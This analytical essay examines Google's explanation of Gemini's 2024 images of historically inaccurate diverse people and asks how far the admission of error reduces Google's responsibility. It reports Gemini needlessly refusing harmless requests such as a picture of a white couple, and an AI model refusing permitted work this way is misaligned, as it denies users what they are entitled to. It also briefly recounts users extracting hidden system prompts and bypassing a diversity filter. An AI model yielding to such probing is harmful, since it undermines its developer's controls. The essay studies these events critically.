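# Google's "Unintended Error" Explanation for Gemini's 2024 Images, and Whether It Reduces Responsibility

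## What Gemini's image generator did and how Google explained it

Gemini, formerly Bard, is Google's general-purpose chatbot. In February 2024 its image generator drew Nazi-era German soldiers, popes and founders of the United States as people of many ethnicities and both sexes. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It said it had adjusted the system to show a range of people, but that the adjustment had unintentionally affected requests where a range made no sense. In a tuning-error explanation like this one, a developer publicly attributes a bad output to an adjustment that had unintended effects. OpenAI and xAI have since offered other such explanations, and a 2025 US executive order cited images like Gemini's as a warning. People who fully accept Google's explanation can still disagree about whether it reduces or increases the company's responsibility.

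### The events of 2024

Google added image generation to Bard on 1 February 2024, the date of its announcement *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). In the main launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, Google offered the feature for free, in English, in most countries, and listed several safeguards: watermarks, limits on violent and sexual content, and filters against pictures of named people. The list did not mention ethnicity or gender, so users could not have learned from it that Google had adjusted the feature to vary them. Google renamed Bard as Gemini the same month.

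Complaints spread on the social network X around 20 February. *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, by Robertson in The Verge, describes how a former Google employee posted results for requests such as "a Swedish woman", which appeared to show mostly or only people of colour. Right-wing accounts took up the criticism and requested images of historical figures. The Washington Post describes one widely shared post with four results for a portrait of an American Founding Father: a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same account requested images of a pope and posted the results, an Indian woman and a Black man. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, spread the posts further.

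On 21 February, Google admitted on X that some historical images were inaccurate, and added that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" because people around the world use the product. On 22 February it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published a longer explanation on 23 February, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote to staff on 27 February. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, took questions about the affair at a hackathon, which *'We messed up' Google's attempt to avoid bias allows AI to rewrite* (Milmo and Hern, 2024) dates to 2 March.

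The pause lasted much longer than Google expected. Demis Hassabis, who heads the research division Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that he hoped to have the feature back within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind chief says Google’s bungled AI faces feature is returning soon* (2024). Google announced the feature's return at the end of August, about six months later. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying subscribers would get early access to images of people made with a new model, Imagen 3, starting in English. Google did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It also said that it had improved its test sets and its red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find problems before the public does.

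### The statements by Krawczyk, Raghavan, Pichai and Brin

Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Gemini, explained early on in a post on X that Google designs its image generation "to reflect our global user base" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). He wrote that Google would continue to do this for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and Google would tune further to allow for that. He thus defended the policy and conceded only that Google had applied it too broadly. Some of the disputed requests, however, are neither clearly open-ended nor clearly historical. For example, "an image of a pope" names no period. The Catholic Church bars women from the office, but The Washington Post pointed out that several of the likely contenders to succeed Pope Francis were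 Black men from African countries.

Raghavan (2024) gave the fullest account, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He repeated the dog-walker example and the argument that Gemini serves people around the world. He then wrote that users should get exactly what they ask for when they specify a type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or people in a particular cultural or historical context. According to him, two separate things went wrong.

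One failure was misapplied diversity tuning. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The other was needless refusal. The model had "over time" become much more cautious than Google intended, so it treated harmless requests as sensitive and returned nothing. In the public row, people treated the two as one problem, because an Asian soldier in a Nazi uniform and a refusal to draw a white couple could both look like hostility to white people. But a system can have either failure without the other. Raghavan attributed the wrong pictures to a gap in Google's tuning, whereas he described the refusals as a change in the model, without saying what had changed in the three weeks since launch.

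Raghavan then wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any group, or to make inaccurate historical images. He promised extensive testing before the feature came back. He also said Google would act when it found embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results, but would not promise that they would stop. That disclaimer disappointed Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators. He told the Associated Press that for a company with Google's data and record in search, accurate or inoffensive results "should be a fairly low bar".

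Hassabis gave the same explanation at a trade fair in Barcelona. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) reports him saying that Google had a "well-intended feature" and had applied it "too bluntly".

Pichai's memo differs in tone from Raghavan's post. Albergotti (2024) printed it in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, and Google confirmed that it was genuine. Pichai was writing about Gemini's text answers as well as its images, since by then users had also caught the chatbot equating Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. He wrote that some responses had "shown bias", a word Raghavan did not use in his post, and that this was "completely unacceptable and we got it wrong". He gave no cause and did not say what Google had intended. The remedies he listed were structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes,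 stronger evaluations and red-teaming, and technical recommendations. Since he ordered better launch processes, he presumably thought the old ones were part of the problem.

Brin came closest to saying so outright. According to the lightly edited transcript in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*, he said that Google had "definitely messed up on the image generation" and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing". In another well-known remark, he said that Google had not fully understood why the model "leans left in many cases" and did not intend it to. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports this remark in its coverage of the images, but in the transcript Brin has already moved on to the text models, which people had begun to probe because of the images. The remark is therefore poor evidence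 that the diversity tuning puzzled Google. Brin was also not always speaking for the company, and CNBC's *Google co founder Sergey Brin says in rare public appearance that company* (2024) notes that he described some of his answers that day as personal.

### Tuning and prompt rewriting

Tuning is any choice made after a model's basic training that steers its outputs, including further training, written instructions and rewriting users' requests. Developers of image generators have a reason to tune them, because the models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly from American and European websites, and reproduce the most common associations in them, sometimes in exaggerated form. When The Washington Post asked a model called Stable Diffusion XL for a person receiving social services, it produced only images of non-white people, although 63 percent of American food stamp recipients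 were white. Adding a rule to the finished model is faster and cheaper than cleaning up the training data.

Prompt rewriting is a rule of that sort, in which software changes the user's request before the image model receives it. Suppose a user types "portrait of a chef". The software sends the model "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous", and the user never sees the added words. A request for "portrait of a German soldier in 1943" doesn't name an ethnicity either. If the software adds one whenever the user leaves it out, it treats the soldier the same way as the chef, and an image of an Asian woman in a Nazi-era uniform is consistent with the rule. Preventing that result requires another rule for requests where the setting already determines who the people were.

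That fits Raghavan's description of the tuning, but he never says that Gemini rewrote prompts. Google confirmed that the feature ran on a model called Imagen 2, that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that the tuning didn't account for cases where a range was wrong. Outsiders have had to infer how the tuning worked.

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team and was by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, gave The Washington Post two hypotheses about how Gemini produced the images. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests without showing the user. Or it might have left the requests alone and ranked the results. For example, the system could make ten images, analyse the skin tones in them, and rank those of darker-skinned people higher, so that they filled most of the four places the user saw. Google declined to answer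 the newspaper's questions.

Other reports suggest that Gemini rewrote users' requests before generating images. OpenAI already had ChatGPT rewrite requests to make its images more diverse, and The Decoder concluded that Google "appears to use a similar mechanism". Conor Grogan, a crypto investor, got Gemini to output what looked like its hidden instructions. The output, as quoted in the AI Incident Database's copy of The Guardian's article, included an order to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities terms if I forgot to do so". In *Google's Culture of Fear* (Pirate Wires, 4 March 2024), Solana cited unnamed people close to the project, who described a separate, smaller language model that turned "show me an auto mechanic" into several requests for mechanics of stated ethnicities.

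This evidence is not conclusive, because a chatbot can invent instructions when a user presses it for them, and Solana's sources are anonymous in an article openly hostile to Google. Prompt rewriting is still probably the right explanation. The choice between Mitchell's two mechanisms matters less for responsibility than it might, because somebody at Google would have had to build either one on purpose.

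### How much outsiders could verify

Nobody outside Google knows how often Gemini made such pictures. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six ordinary requests, including an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got pictures of white people. This is evidence against the claim that Gemini would not depict white people, though six requests from one reporter are a small sample.

AP could not verify which prompts produced the images of a Black female founder and of Black and Asian soldiers. Someone could have typed "ethnically diverse German soldiers", cropped out the request and posted the same kind of picture even if the system had no fault. The Verge's own tests remove most of that doubt. One of Robertson's colleagues asked the mobile app for "a German soldier from 1943" and got what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for a US senator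 from the 1800s and got results that included apparently Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. A request for "the Founding Fathers" returned almost exclusively white men. The fault was therefore real, as Google admitted, but inconsistent. Robertson ran these tests on the day Google announced that it was already working on changes, so early repairs may explain some of the inconsistency.

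The evidence on refusals is weaker. AP found on 23 February that Gemini would not make images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, but by then Google had switched off pictures of people, which would have blocked pictures of crowds too. On desktop, Robertson could not get images of German soldiers from the Nazi period or a nineteenth-century American president. That may also have been a temporary restriction.

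### Two readings of Google's motives

Albergotti, who published Pichai's memo, argued that Google had acted in good faith. As he understood it, nobody at Google had meant Gemini to draw the pope as a woman, and the company had made technical errors while trying to make the product less biased. This would be overcorrection, in which a measure against one bias goes too far, or applies where it should not, and produces a different error. There does seem to have been a bias to correct. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarises a Wired investigation, reports that early prototypes of the image generator produced racial stereotypes.

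The rival explanation is that the images came from an ideological aim. *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) cites former employees who blamed a corporate culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion above good products. One, a former AI researcher at Google, said that a model is "just a series of decisions that humans have made". The most prominent source, Shaun Maguire, had worked in Google's investment arm and left in 2019. He spoke mainly about hiring, and a spokesperson for that arm called his claims baseless. Such testimony may describe the company accurately but reveal little about how a team tuned an image generator five years later.

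Solana's report deals more directly with the product, and it includes a claim that the team was warned before launch. According to Solana's sources, the team did regard the Black and Asian Nazis as a failure, because people of colour would find them offensive. They said the team did not mind how rarely white people appeared. If that is right, Google told the truth about the pictures that made the headlines, and the dispute is about the ordinary ones.

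The ideological reading therefore covers two accusations. The more serious is that Google wanted fewer white people in the pictures than the requests called for. This would be deliberate slant, a systematic lean in a model's outputs that the developer intended. The milder accusation is that staff who shared an outlook were slow to notice a fault or afraid to report it. Someone can believe the milder accusation and also believe everything Google said about its intentions.

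### Answerability, blameworthiness and liability

Calling Google responsible for the images can mean three things. Answerability means having to explain a result and give reasons for the choices behind it, which Google took on when Raghavan published his post. Blameworthiness means deserving resentment, criticism or censure for a result. Liability means owing repair, compensation or a penalty, with or without blame. For example, a shop that sells a faulty kettle may owe the customer a refund even if nobody there could have known about the fault. An explanation that reduces one kind of responsibility may leave the others unchanged or increase them.

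Does conceding an unintended error reduce a developer's responsibility or increase it? Does an unintended slant, whether or not the developer foresaw it, differ morally from a deliberate one when both follow from choices the developer made knowingly? Google knew that it was tuning Gemini to show a range of people, but Raghavan's post leaves open whether the company knew how that tuning would affect a request for an image of a soldier from 1943.

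## What Google's admission concedes and what it excuses

In his post of 23 February, Raghavan apologises, defends the policy of showing a range of people, denies that Google intended the pictures, promises more testing, and warns that Gemini will keep making mistakes. A reader can accept some of these and reject others, for example by agreeing with the policy but finding the apology inadequate.

### Defending the aim and excusing the result

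In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of answering an accusation. Someone who offers a justification admits doing the thing but argues that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. Someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but argues that it is unfair to say flatly "he did it", perhaps because it was partly an accident or because he was really doing something else. For example, someone who drops a tea tray to head off an emotional scene has a justification, while someone who drops it because of a wasp has an excuse.

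Raghavan justifies Google's policy by appealing to what users around the world may want. He could instead have cited the stereotypes that image generators reproduce without tuning.

If the reason for showing a range of people is that users want one, it applies only when they do. Someone who asks for a German soldier from 1943 presumably doesn't, so the reason for varying dog walkers doesn't justify varying soldiers. Raghavan accepts this limit, since he exempts historical requests from the policy.

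That leaves the pictures of soldiers without a justification, and for them Google offers an excuse: "This wasn't what we intended." In doing so, Google concedes that the pictures were wrong, that its own tuning produced them, and that these were cases that should "clearly" not have shown a range. The word "clearly" is the most damaging concession, because Google can no longer plead that the cases were hard. Austin remarked that the average excuse only gets us "out of the fire into the frying pan", since a person who answers a charge of malice by pleading clumsiness still admits to being clumsy.

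### Accident, mistake or failure to appreciate the situation

Austin's distinction between mistakes and accidents helps clarify what Google is confessing to. He illustrated it with two stories about donkeys. In the first, a man decides to shoot his own donkey, takes aim, fires, and finds that he has killed his neighbour's. In the second, he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's. Austin left readers to choose the right word for each story, but later in the paper he observed that in an accident something befalls you, whereas by mistake you take the wrong one. So the first man shot the donkey by mistake and the second by accident.

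The pictures of soldiers were not an accident in this sense, because no bad luck came between the tuning and the result. They don't quite match the first story either, because that man picked out the wrong animal, while Google succeeded in making Gemini vary the people in its images, as it intended.

A closer match is the failure to appreciate a situation, which Austin thought people too often overlook. Military planners can have excellent intelligence and principles and still choose a disastrous plan, because they never put the facts into a form to which the principles apply. He compared this to a pupil who knows all about quadratic equations, and all the relevant facts about pipes and plumbers, but arrives at the answer "3½ men". Google's staff presumably knew who had served in the German army in 1943, and they had a defensible principle about variety, but on Raghavan's account nobody effectively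 applied the two together.

Raghavan writes that "our tuning" failed to account for certain cases, which obscures the role of the people who wrote the tuning and chose the requests to test it on. Whether historical cases were considered depended on them. Austin classed thoughtlessness and lack of imagination as failures to appreciate a situation, and attributing an error to either one blames a person as much as it excuses them. Brin's remark about poor testing also fits this reading.

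Hassabis's phrase, that Google applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", is more ambiguous. Austin showed that moving an adverb can change what a sentence means. "Clumsily he trod on the snail" means that he was clumsy to tread on it at all, and did so while doing something else. "He trod on the snail clumsily" suggests that he was trying to tread on it and did it badly. Google claims something like the first, that the soldiers were a clumsy by-product of varying people. Critics who suspect deliberate slant believe something like the second, that Google wanted fewer white people in the pictures and did this so crudely that people noticed. Either side could accept "too bluntly", so the phrase doesn't settle the dispute about motive.

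### One run of the system under several descriptions

Philosophers of action argue that the same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. This answers a natural objection to Google's excuse, that the variety can hardly have been unintended because somebody built the feature to vary people. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who, in a single action, moves his arm up and down, works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people inside, because someone has contaminated the water. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is pumping intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally. Donald Davidson gave a similar example in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), in which he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler.

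Take the request that The Verge tried, for a German soldier from 1943, and one of the results, a picture of a Black man. At least four descriptions fit that run of the system:

- Gemini answered a request for a picture.
- Gemini added variety to images of people.
- Gemini depicted a Nazi-era soldier as Black.
- Gemini gave the user a false picture of history.

By Google's account, it intended the first two but not the others. So "Google did this on purpose" and "Google didn't intend this" can both be true if "this" refers to a different description in each.

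Austin thought that many disputes about excuses arise because nobody states what the excuse is for. He discussed *Regina v. Finney*, an 1874 manslaughter case in which Finney, an asylum attendant, turned on a hot tap, believing that a patient had left the bath, and scalded him to death. Austin noted that Finney turned on the hot tap by mistake, but that it would be wrong to say he scalded the patient by mistake. The excuse applies to only one description of the act. Raghavan's excuse likewise covers the refusals and the inaccurate pictures, but not the decision to add variety, which he defends.

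Anscombe's man is still pumping while the water flows, whereas Google's staff finished the tuning before the user typed anything, and it applied to requests they had never seen. A better comparison is a woman who sets her alarm for seven every day and wakes the whole household on a Sunday. She didn't intend to wake anyone on Sunday, and may never have thought about Sundays, but she set the alarm for every day. Her excuse is true, but it reduces her responsibility only a little.

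Davidson also drew a conclusion that helps Google's critics. In "Agency" (1971), he argued that a person is the agent of whatever he does that is intentional under some description. Someone who deliberately spills a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, is the agent of spilling the coffee, even though he didn't mean to spill coffee. If somebody jogs his arm, the spill isn't his act. The pictures resemble the first case. Assuming that a company can have intentions, depicting the soldier as Black was something Google did through its product.

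How much blame someone deserves for a result depends on more than whether they caused it or intended it. The essay *J L Austin on excuses* imagines a man who digs a trench across a road to water his geraniums, and argues that he would be fully responsible for an accident he never intended. The example is persuasive because a trench in a road is obviously dangerous. It applies to Google only if the risk of Gemini producing those pictures was similarly obvious.

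### The appeal to hallucination

Near the end of his post, Raghavan warns that hallucinations are a known problem with all large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, and that sometimes "the AI just gets things wrong". A hallucination is something a model makes up and presents as real, such as a court case that never took place. Raghavan has already blamed the tuning for the soldiers, and he gives this warning under next steps, so he doesn't quite claim that they were hallucinations. But a reader who sees the warning a few lines after the excuse could easily take it for part of the explanation. Hassabis encouraged a similar thought when he counted such unexpected outcomes among the "nuances" of advanced AI, according to Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*.

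Inventing a fact and carrying out an instruction too broadly are different failures. When a chatbot invents a court case, its developer cannot usually point to a decision that produced that case. Gemini's images of soldiers were more like an instruction carried out too broadly. The pictures that users complained about were wrong in the range of people they showed, which Google had specifically tuned.

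Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes a query that bypassed Gemini's diversity filter and went directly to the model, which produced a historically accurate result. This informal test proves little by itself, but it is the right kind of test, because a mistake that disappears when the filter is bypassed was probably caused by the filter rather than by a gap in what the model had learned.

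The two failures are not entirely distinct. If Gemini rewrote prompts with a language model, as seems likely, Google's engineers could not have predicted exactly which terms it would add to each request. That might help explain why a request for the Founding Fathers produced almost only white men while a request for a nineteenth-century senator did not. A commentator named Wong told Tom's Guide that the affair showed someone giving a language model instructions and getting results quite unlike the ones they had predicted. Even so, hallucination is a weakness of every such model, whereas someone at Google wrote the overly broad instruction (or a ranking rule with the same purpose) and could have changed it.

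The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) mentions another possible defence, that image generators aren't meant to be historically accurate because making things up is a feature of how they work. That is reasonable for image generators in general, but Google cannot rely on it after telling users that they should get accurate pictures when they ask about particular historical contexts.

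The refusals fit neither pattern neatly. A chatbot that declines to draw a white couple hasn't invented anything, and Raghavan doesn't trace the refusals to an instruction that was too broad. His phrase "way more cautious than we intended" implies that Google intended some caution but got too much, presumably because of some change to the safety tuning. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2024), noted that he didn't explain which prompts he meant. He explains the refusals least, and his account of them comes closest to Austin's idea of an accident, as something that happened to Google.

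### The post as an apology

The apology is half a sentence, in which Google is "sorry the feature didn't work well". Tavuchis (1991), in the sociological study *Mea Culpa*, describes apologising as admitting one's own fault to the party one has wronged, and asks how apologies differ from excuses, disclaimers and justifications. Raghavan offers all four, if his refusal to promise an end to offensive results counts as a disclaimer. Google can consistently defend the policy and apologise for the pictures. The excuse is harder to combine with the apology because both concern the pictures, and the more the excuse succeeds, the less fault Google has to apologise for.

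The philosopher Nick Smith's *I Was Wrong* (2008) sets a much more demanding standard, which he calls the categorical apology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* lists twelve conditions for it, including an agreed factual record, acceptance of blame, and a separate account of each harm and of the principle behind it. According to Murphy's review of Smith's later book, *Justice Through Apologies*, Smith reduces these conditions to four demands: give a detailed account, accept blame where it is due, compensate, and don't repeat the offence.

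Google meets these in part. Raghavan acknowledges that the pictures were wrong, attributes them to Google's own tuning, states the standard that Google missed, and says that pictures of people will stay off until Google has improved them significantly. Compensation hardly arises for a free feature. But he leaves out a lot:

- He doesn't give the wording of any instruction, or say whether Google rewrote prompts or ranked results.
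- He doesn't say who approved the tuning. The subject is "we" almost throughout.
- He promises "extensive testing" but doesn't say what Google had tested before the launch.
- He mentions no actual picture, whether of a soldier, a pope or a founder.
- He doesn't say whom the pictures or the refusals wronged.

The last omission weakens the apology most. A Black user who saw Black people in Nazi uniforms, someone whose family the Nazis murdered, and a user who couldn't get a picture of a white couple may all have different complaints. By apologizing that the feature didn't work well, Google treats them all as customers with a faulty product.

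Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, also asks whether the offender resists calling the offence an accident or denying intent to harm. By that test, "This wasn't what we intended" counts against Google. The test seems too strict here, because if Google really didn't intend the pictures, an accurate factual record has to include that. The better complaint is that Raghavan never writes that Google should have found the fault before its users did, though his promise of testing implies it. A full apology for carelessness would include that admission.

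His refusal to promise that Gemini won't produce offensive results is easier to defend, because no developer could keep such a promise. He could still have promised that Google would not release the feature again until it had checked how the tuning affected historical requests.

Pichai went further in his memo to Google's employees, admitting bias and promising to "review what happened", as Gizmodo's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Says Its Malfunctioning Gemini AI Is ‘Unacceptable’* reports. If an apology is a plea to the people one has wronged, he made this franker admission to the wrong people. The public read it only because journalists published it.

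### Reasons for withholding details

It may be unfair to measure a company against an ideal designed for individuals. Koehn (2017), in *Preliminary Thoughts on Types of Apologies*, questions the assumption that every sound apology must have the features of a good personal one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars who drop the personal model judge a group's sincerity by what it does afterwards, not by its feelings. Google looks better by this measure because it kept the feature off for about six months and reported improvements to its testing before bringing it back, though outsiders had little means of checking them. Murphy also notes that Smith himself doesn't demand every element of a categorical apology for every wrong. Inaccurate pictures that Google withdrew within days probably require fewer of those elements than a grave injury would.

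Google may also have had legitimate reasons for silence. Smith points out that a full admission of guilt can amount to complete legal defeat, and that executives who apologise risk breaching their duties to the people whose interests they manage. Publishing the text of safety instructions could help users get round the limits on violent or sexual pictures. Naming the employee who wrote the diversity instruction would have exposed one person to public fury over a decision that others probably approved. Raghavan was writing only three days after the complaints began to spread, and Google may not have had every answer by then.

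These reasons justify withholding employees' names and the text of abuse filters better than they justify withholding the diversity tuning. The software developer John Carmack, quoted by The Decoder, argued that companies should publish such instructions and "proudly stand behind" them. He is right at least about the diversity tuning, because users who knew that Gemini was adding variety could have worded their requests accordingly, and it is hard to see what harm the knowledge would have done. Legal caution might explain why Google didn't discuss its earlier tests, but Brin talked about them in front of an audience about a week later. None of these reasons prevented Google from acknowledging whom it had wronged.

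Speaking as "we" can also hide who was to blame, which the defence of employees' privacy overlooks. According to the review of *I Was Wrong* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Smith worries that wrongdoers can hide their own blame inside a collective apology. Google's use of "we" protects junior engineers from harassment, but it also shields whoever decided that Gemini was ready to launch.

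## What Google intended, foresaw and failed to check

Google says it didn't intend the pictures. That could be true whether it knew they were coming, suspected they were and went ahead anyway, missed a danger that should have been obvious, or took reasonable care and was unlucky. How much this excuse reduces Google's responsibility depends on which of these happened, and Raghavan's post is consistent with all of them.

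### Four states of mind, and blameless error

Criminal lawyers have a precise vocabulary for these differences. The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for US states to use in writing their own criminal laws. Drawing an inaccurate picture isn't a crime, so the Code doesn't govern Gemini, but the definitions in section 2.02 are useful anyway. Applied to the pictures of Nazi-era soldiers, they come out like this:

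- Purpose: causing the result is the person's "conscious object". Google would have wanted Gemini to draw these soldiers as Black or Asian.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. Google would have been sure that the tuning would produce such pictures and accepted them as the price of varying everyone else.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Google would have realised that the tuning might do this to historical requests and launched without dealing with it.
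- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk but isn't. Nobody at Google would have thought of it, although a reasonable developer would have.

An error is blameless if the person who made it neither foresaw the result nor should have foreseen it. For Google's error to be blameless, the company would have to have taken all reasonable care and still missed the fault.

For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. That threshold makes sense before a court sends someone to prison, but ordinary carelessness can be enough to justify some criticism of a company.

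Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends partly on what the person taking it was trying to achieve. Google could have had Gemini show a range of people when users asked for pictures of dog walkers and still checked how it handled requests for historical images. So the risk Google has to justify is launching without that check, and the main benefit of taking that risk was an earlier launch.

The Code applies these states of mind to each element of an offence separately, so a person can act purposely in one respect and negligently in another. Google purposely varied the people in its images, but its state of mind about the historical images is disputed. In the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely". By that definition, when Google said "This wasn't what we intended", it denied purpose but did not deny knowledge, recklessness or negligence.

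When a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness for guilt, so negligence is not enough. The drafters evidently thought it matters a great deal whether a person was aware of the risk, though how much foresight matters morally is a separate question. The evidence about Google is weakest on awareness.

### Evidence that Google aimed at the pictures

Former employees who spoke to Block and Reingold of The Free Press claimed that Google engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even the tiniest software fixes, according to an extract in Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders*. One of them, a former AI researcher, called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it", as quoted by Mind Matters (2024).

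Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, concludes that Gemini "didn't malfunction at all" and that the result was fully intentional. That doesn't follow from the testimony, because a model can reflect its makers' priorities without producing what they wanted. Even taken at face value, the testimony doesn't identify anyone who wanted false pictures of history. It is also partisan, since the witnesses are critics of Google's diversity policies and were speaking to outlets that share their criticism.

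It's also hard to see why anyone at Google would have wanted pictures of Black people in Nazi uniforms, which offended many of the people the tuning was supposed to serve. Even Solana's sources, who are hostile to the team, say that it regarded those pictures as a failure. Das, another critical former employee, had left before the Gemini affair. He told NPR that Google "tried to correct a problem" and made it much worse, and he recalled product managers with a "narrow view of diversity" that covered only race and sexuality (WKYU, 2024).

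The refusals to draw white people are a little different because they could conceivably have had an ideological motive. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* took Google's first statement as a strong sign that the refusals were "a bug rather than a policy choice". This reading is reasonable, but it relies on Google's own word.

Google must have known that its tuning would make Gemini draw fewer white people. If an untuned model draws mostly white people, making its pictures more racially varied necessarily lowers the share of white people. It is harder to settle whether Google wanted to go below the share that ordinary requests called for, partly because people disagree about the right share for pictures of teachers or football players.

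The testimony about Google's culture is better evidence of negligence than of purpose. If engineers had to record how each change affected diversity, Google routinely checked for too little variety but perhaps not for too much. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a related argument at the time, quoting Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations. Schein thought that a group's basic assumptions become almost impossible to question and that its members would rather distort events than revise those assumptions. Thompson wanted Google to replace its leaders, but his argument implies that they may have been unable to see the fault, not that they wanted it.

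### What Google knew about image generators in general

Imagen was the predecessor of the model behind Gemini's pictures. In a 2022 technical paper, the Google researchers who developed it warned that such tools could help people harass others or spread misinformation, and that they "raise many concerns regarding social and cultural exclusion and bias". According to AP, these considerations informed Google's decision not to release a public demo or the code. AP adds that the pressure to release such products then grew because ChatGPT had set off a race between technology companies.

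So Google can't claim it thought generating pictures of people was safe. But researchers in this field usually worry about bias in untuned models. Warnings about that bias are a reason to tune a model, and they don't cover the risk that the tuning may go too far.

Android Authority's summary of the Wired investigation describes warnings much closer to the launch. Employees who tested an unfiltered version of Gemini's image generator found that requests for a "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. According to one former employee, they asked for more time to fix such problems. They also urged the product team to block pictures of people, fearing that the generator might depict individuals insensitively, but Google launched with those pictures enabled.

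If this account is accurate, the people responsible for the launch knew that colleagues thought pictures of people weren't ready. Whether that makes them reckless about the soldiers depends on how broadly one describes the risk. They had been warned that Gemini might draw people offensively, which a picture of a Black man in a Nazi uniform does, but on this account nobody had warned them that a measure against stereotypes would falsify history. A person can foresee a result under one description and not another, just as with intention, and "something offensive may happen" is so broad that almost any failure would fit it.

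Android Authority suggests that Google then "veered" too far the other way in response to the testers. This is the outlet's inference, but it is plausible. If it is right, Google added or strengthened the diversity tuning late and so had less time to find out what else the tuning did.

### OpenAI's earlier diversity tuning

OpenAI's earlier experience is a better guide to what Google should have foreseen. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI announced a technique for making its image generator's pictures of people more diverse. The company applied it when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* dates the announcement to 18 July 2022, about nineteen months before the complaints about Gemini.

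OpenAI reported that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This figure measures variety, not accuracy. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that on the same day Max Woolf, a BuzzFeed data scientist with early access, posted that the updated model followed his written requests less accurately than before. Other users replied that they had the same trouble. Anyone who followed the field closely could therefore have learned in 2022 that this kind of tuning can increase variety while making images match the user's request less closely.

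OpenAI documented the trade-off in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a public safety report on the next version of the model. Pictures from an early trial had shown mostly white, young and female people, so OpenAI "consciously" chose to portray groups more diversely when a request didn't specify their make-up. It had ChatGPT rewrite requests to do this, and warned that automatic rewriting may change a request's meaning. In one of the report's examples, the rewritten request for a picture of a potato kingdom put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

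OpenAI also disclosed that the version it launched scored 64.0 on its own measure of how well the rewriting worked, while a version with an extra rewriting step scored 77.1. (The scores are meaningful only relative to each other.) It chose the simpler version for speed, performance and user experience. OpenAI knew that its tuning would sometimes misfire and launched anyway, which shows that a developer in this position can know about such a risk and measure it. Launching with that knowledge isn't automatically reckless, because a small and disclosed risk may be justifiable.

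Later that October, users got ChatGPT to reveal what appeared to be the actual instruction. Willison (2023) described it in *Now add a walrus* on 26 October and reproduced the leak himself. OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed the text, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*, which printed it in full. The text is probably genuine, since ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts and the system card describes the same policy.

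The instruction required ChatGPT to "diversify depictions of ALL images with people" by stating each person's descent and gender. ChatGPT was to leave memes, the origins of fictional characters and unseen people alone, and to preserve the intent of the original request, but there was no explicit exception for history. The closest was a requirement that choices be "grounded in reality", but its example was that people in the same occupation should not all be of one gender or race. Soldiering is an occupation, so a language model could easily have taken that example as a reason to vary the race and gender of soldiers in 1943.

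Google's critics and its defenders can both use this. The exception for fictional characters suggests that someone at OpenAI had noticed that the subject of a picture can determine a person's ethnicity even if the request never mentions it. That reasoning extends easily to historical figures, and the text was public for more than three months before Google's launch. But OpenAI had more experience with this kind of tuning than almost anyone, and it apparently hadn't written an exception for historical figures either. Baum and Villasenor (2024) note in *Rendering misrepresentation* that Meta's image generator also drew criticism for racially diverse Founding Fathers.

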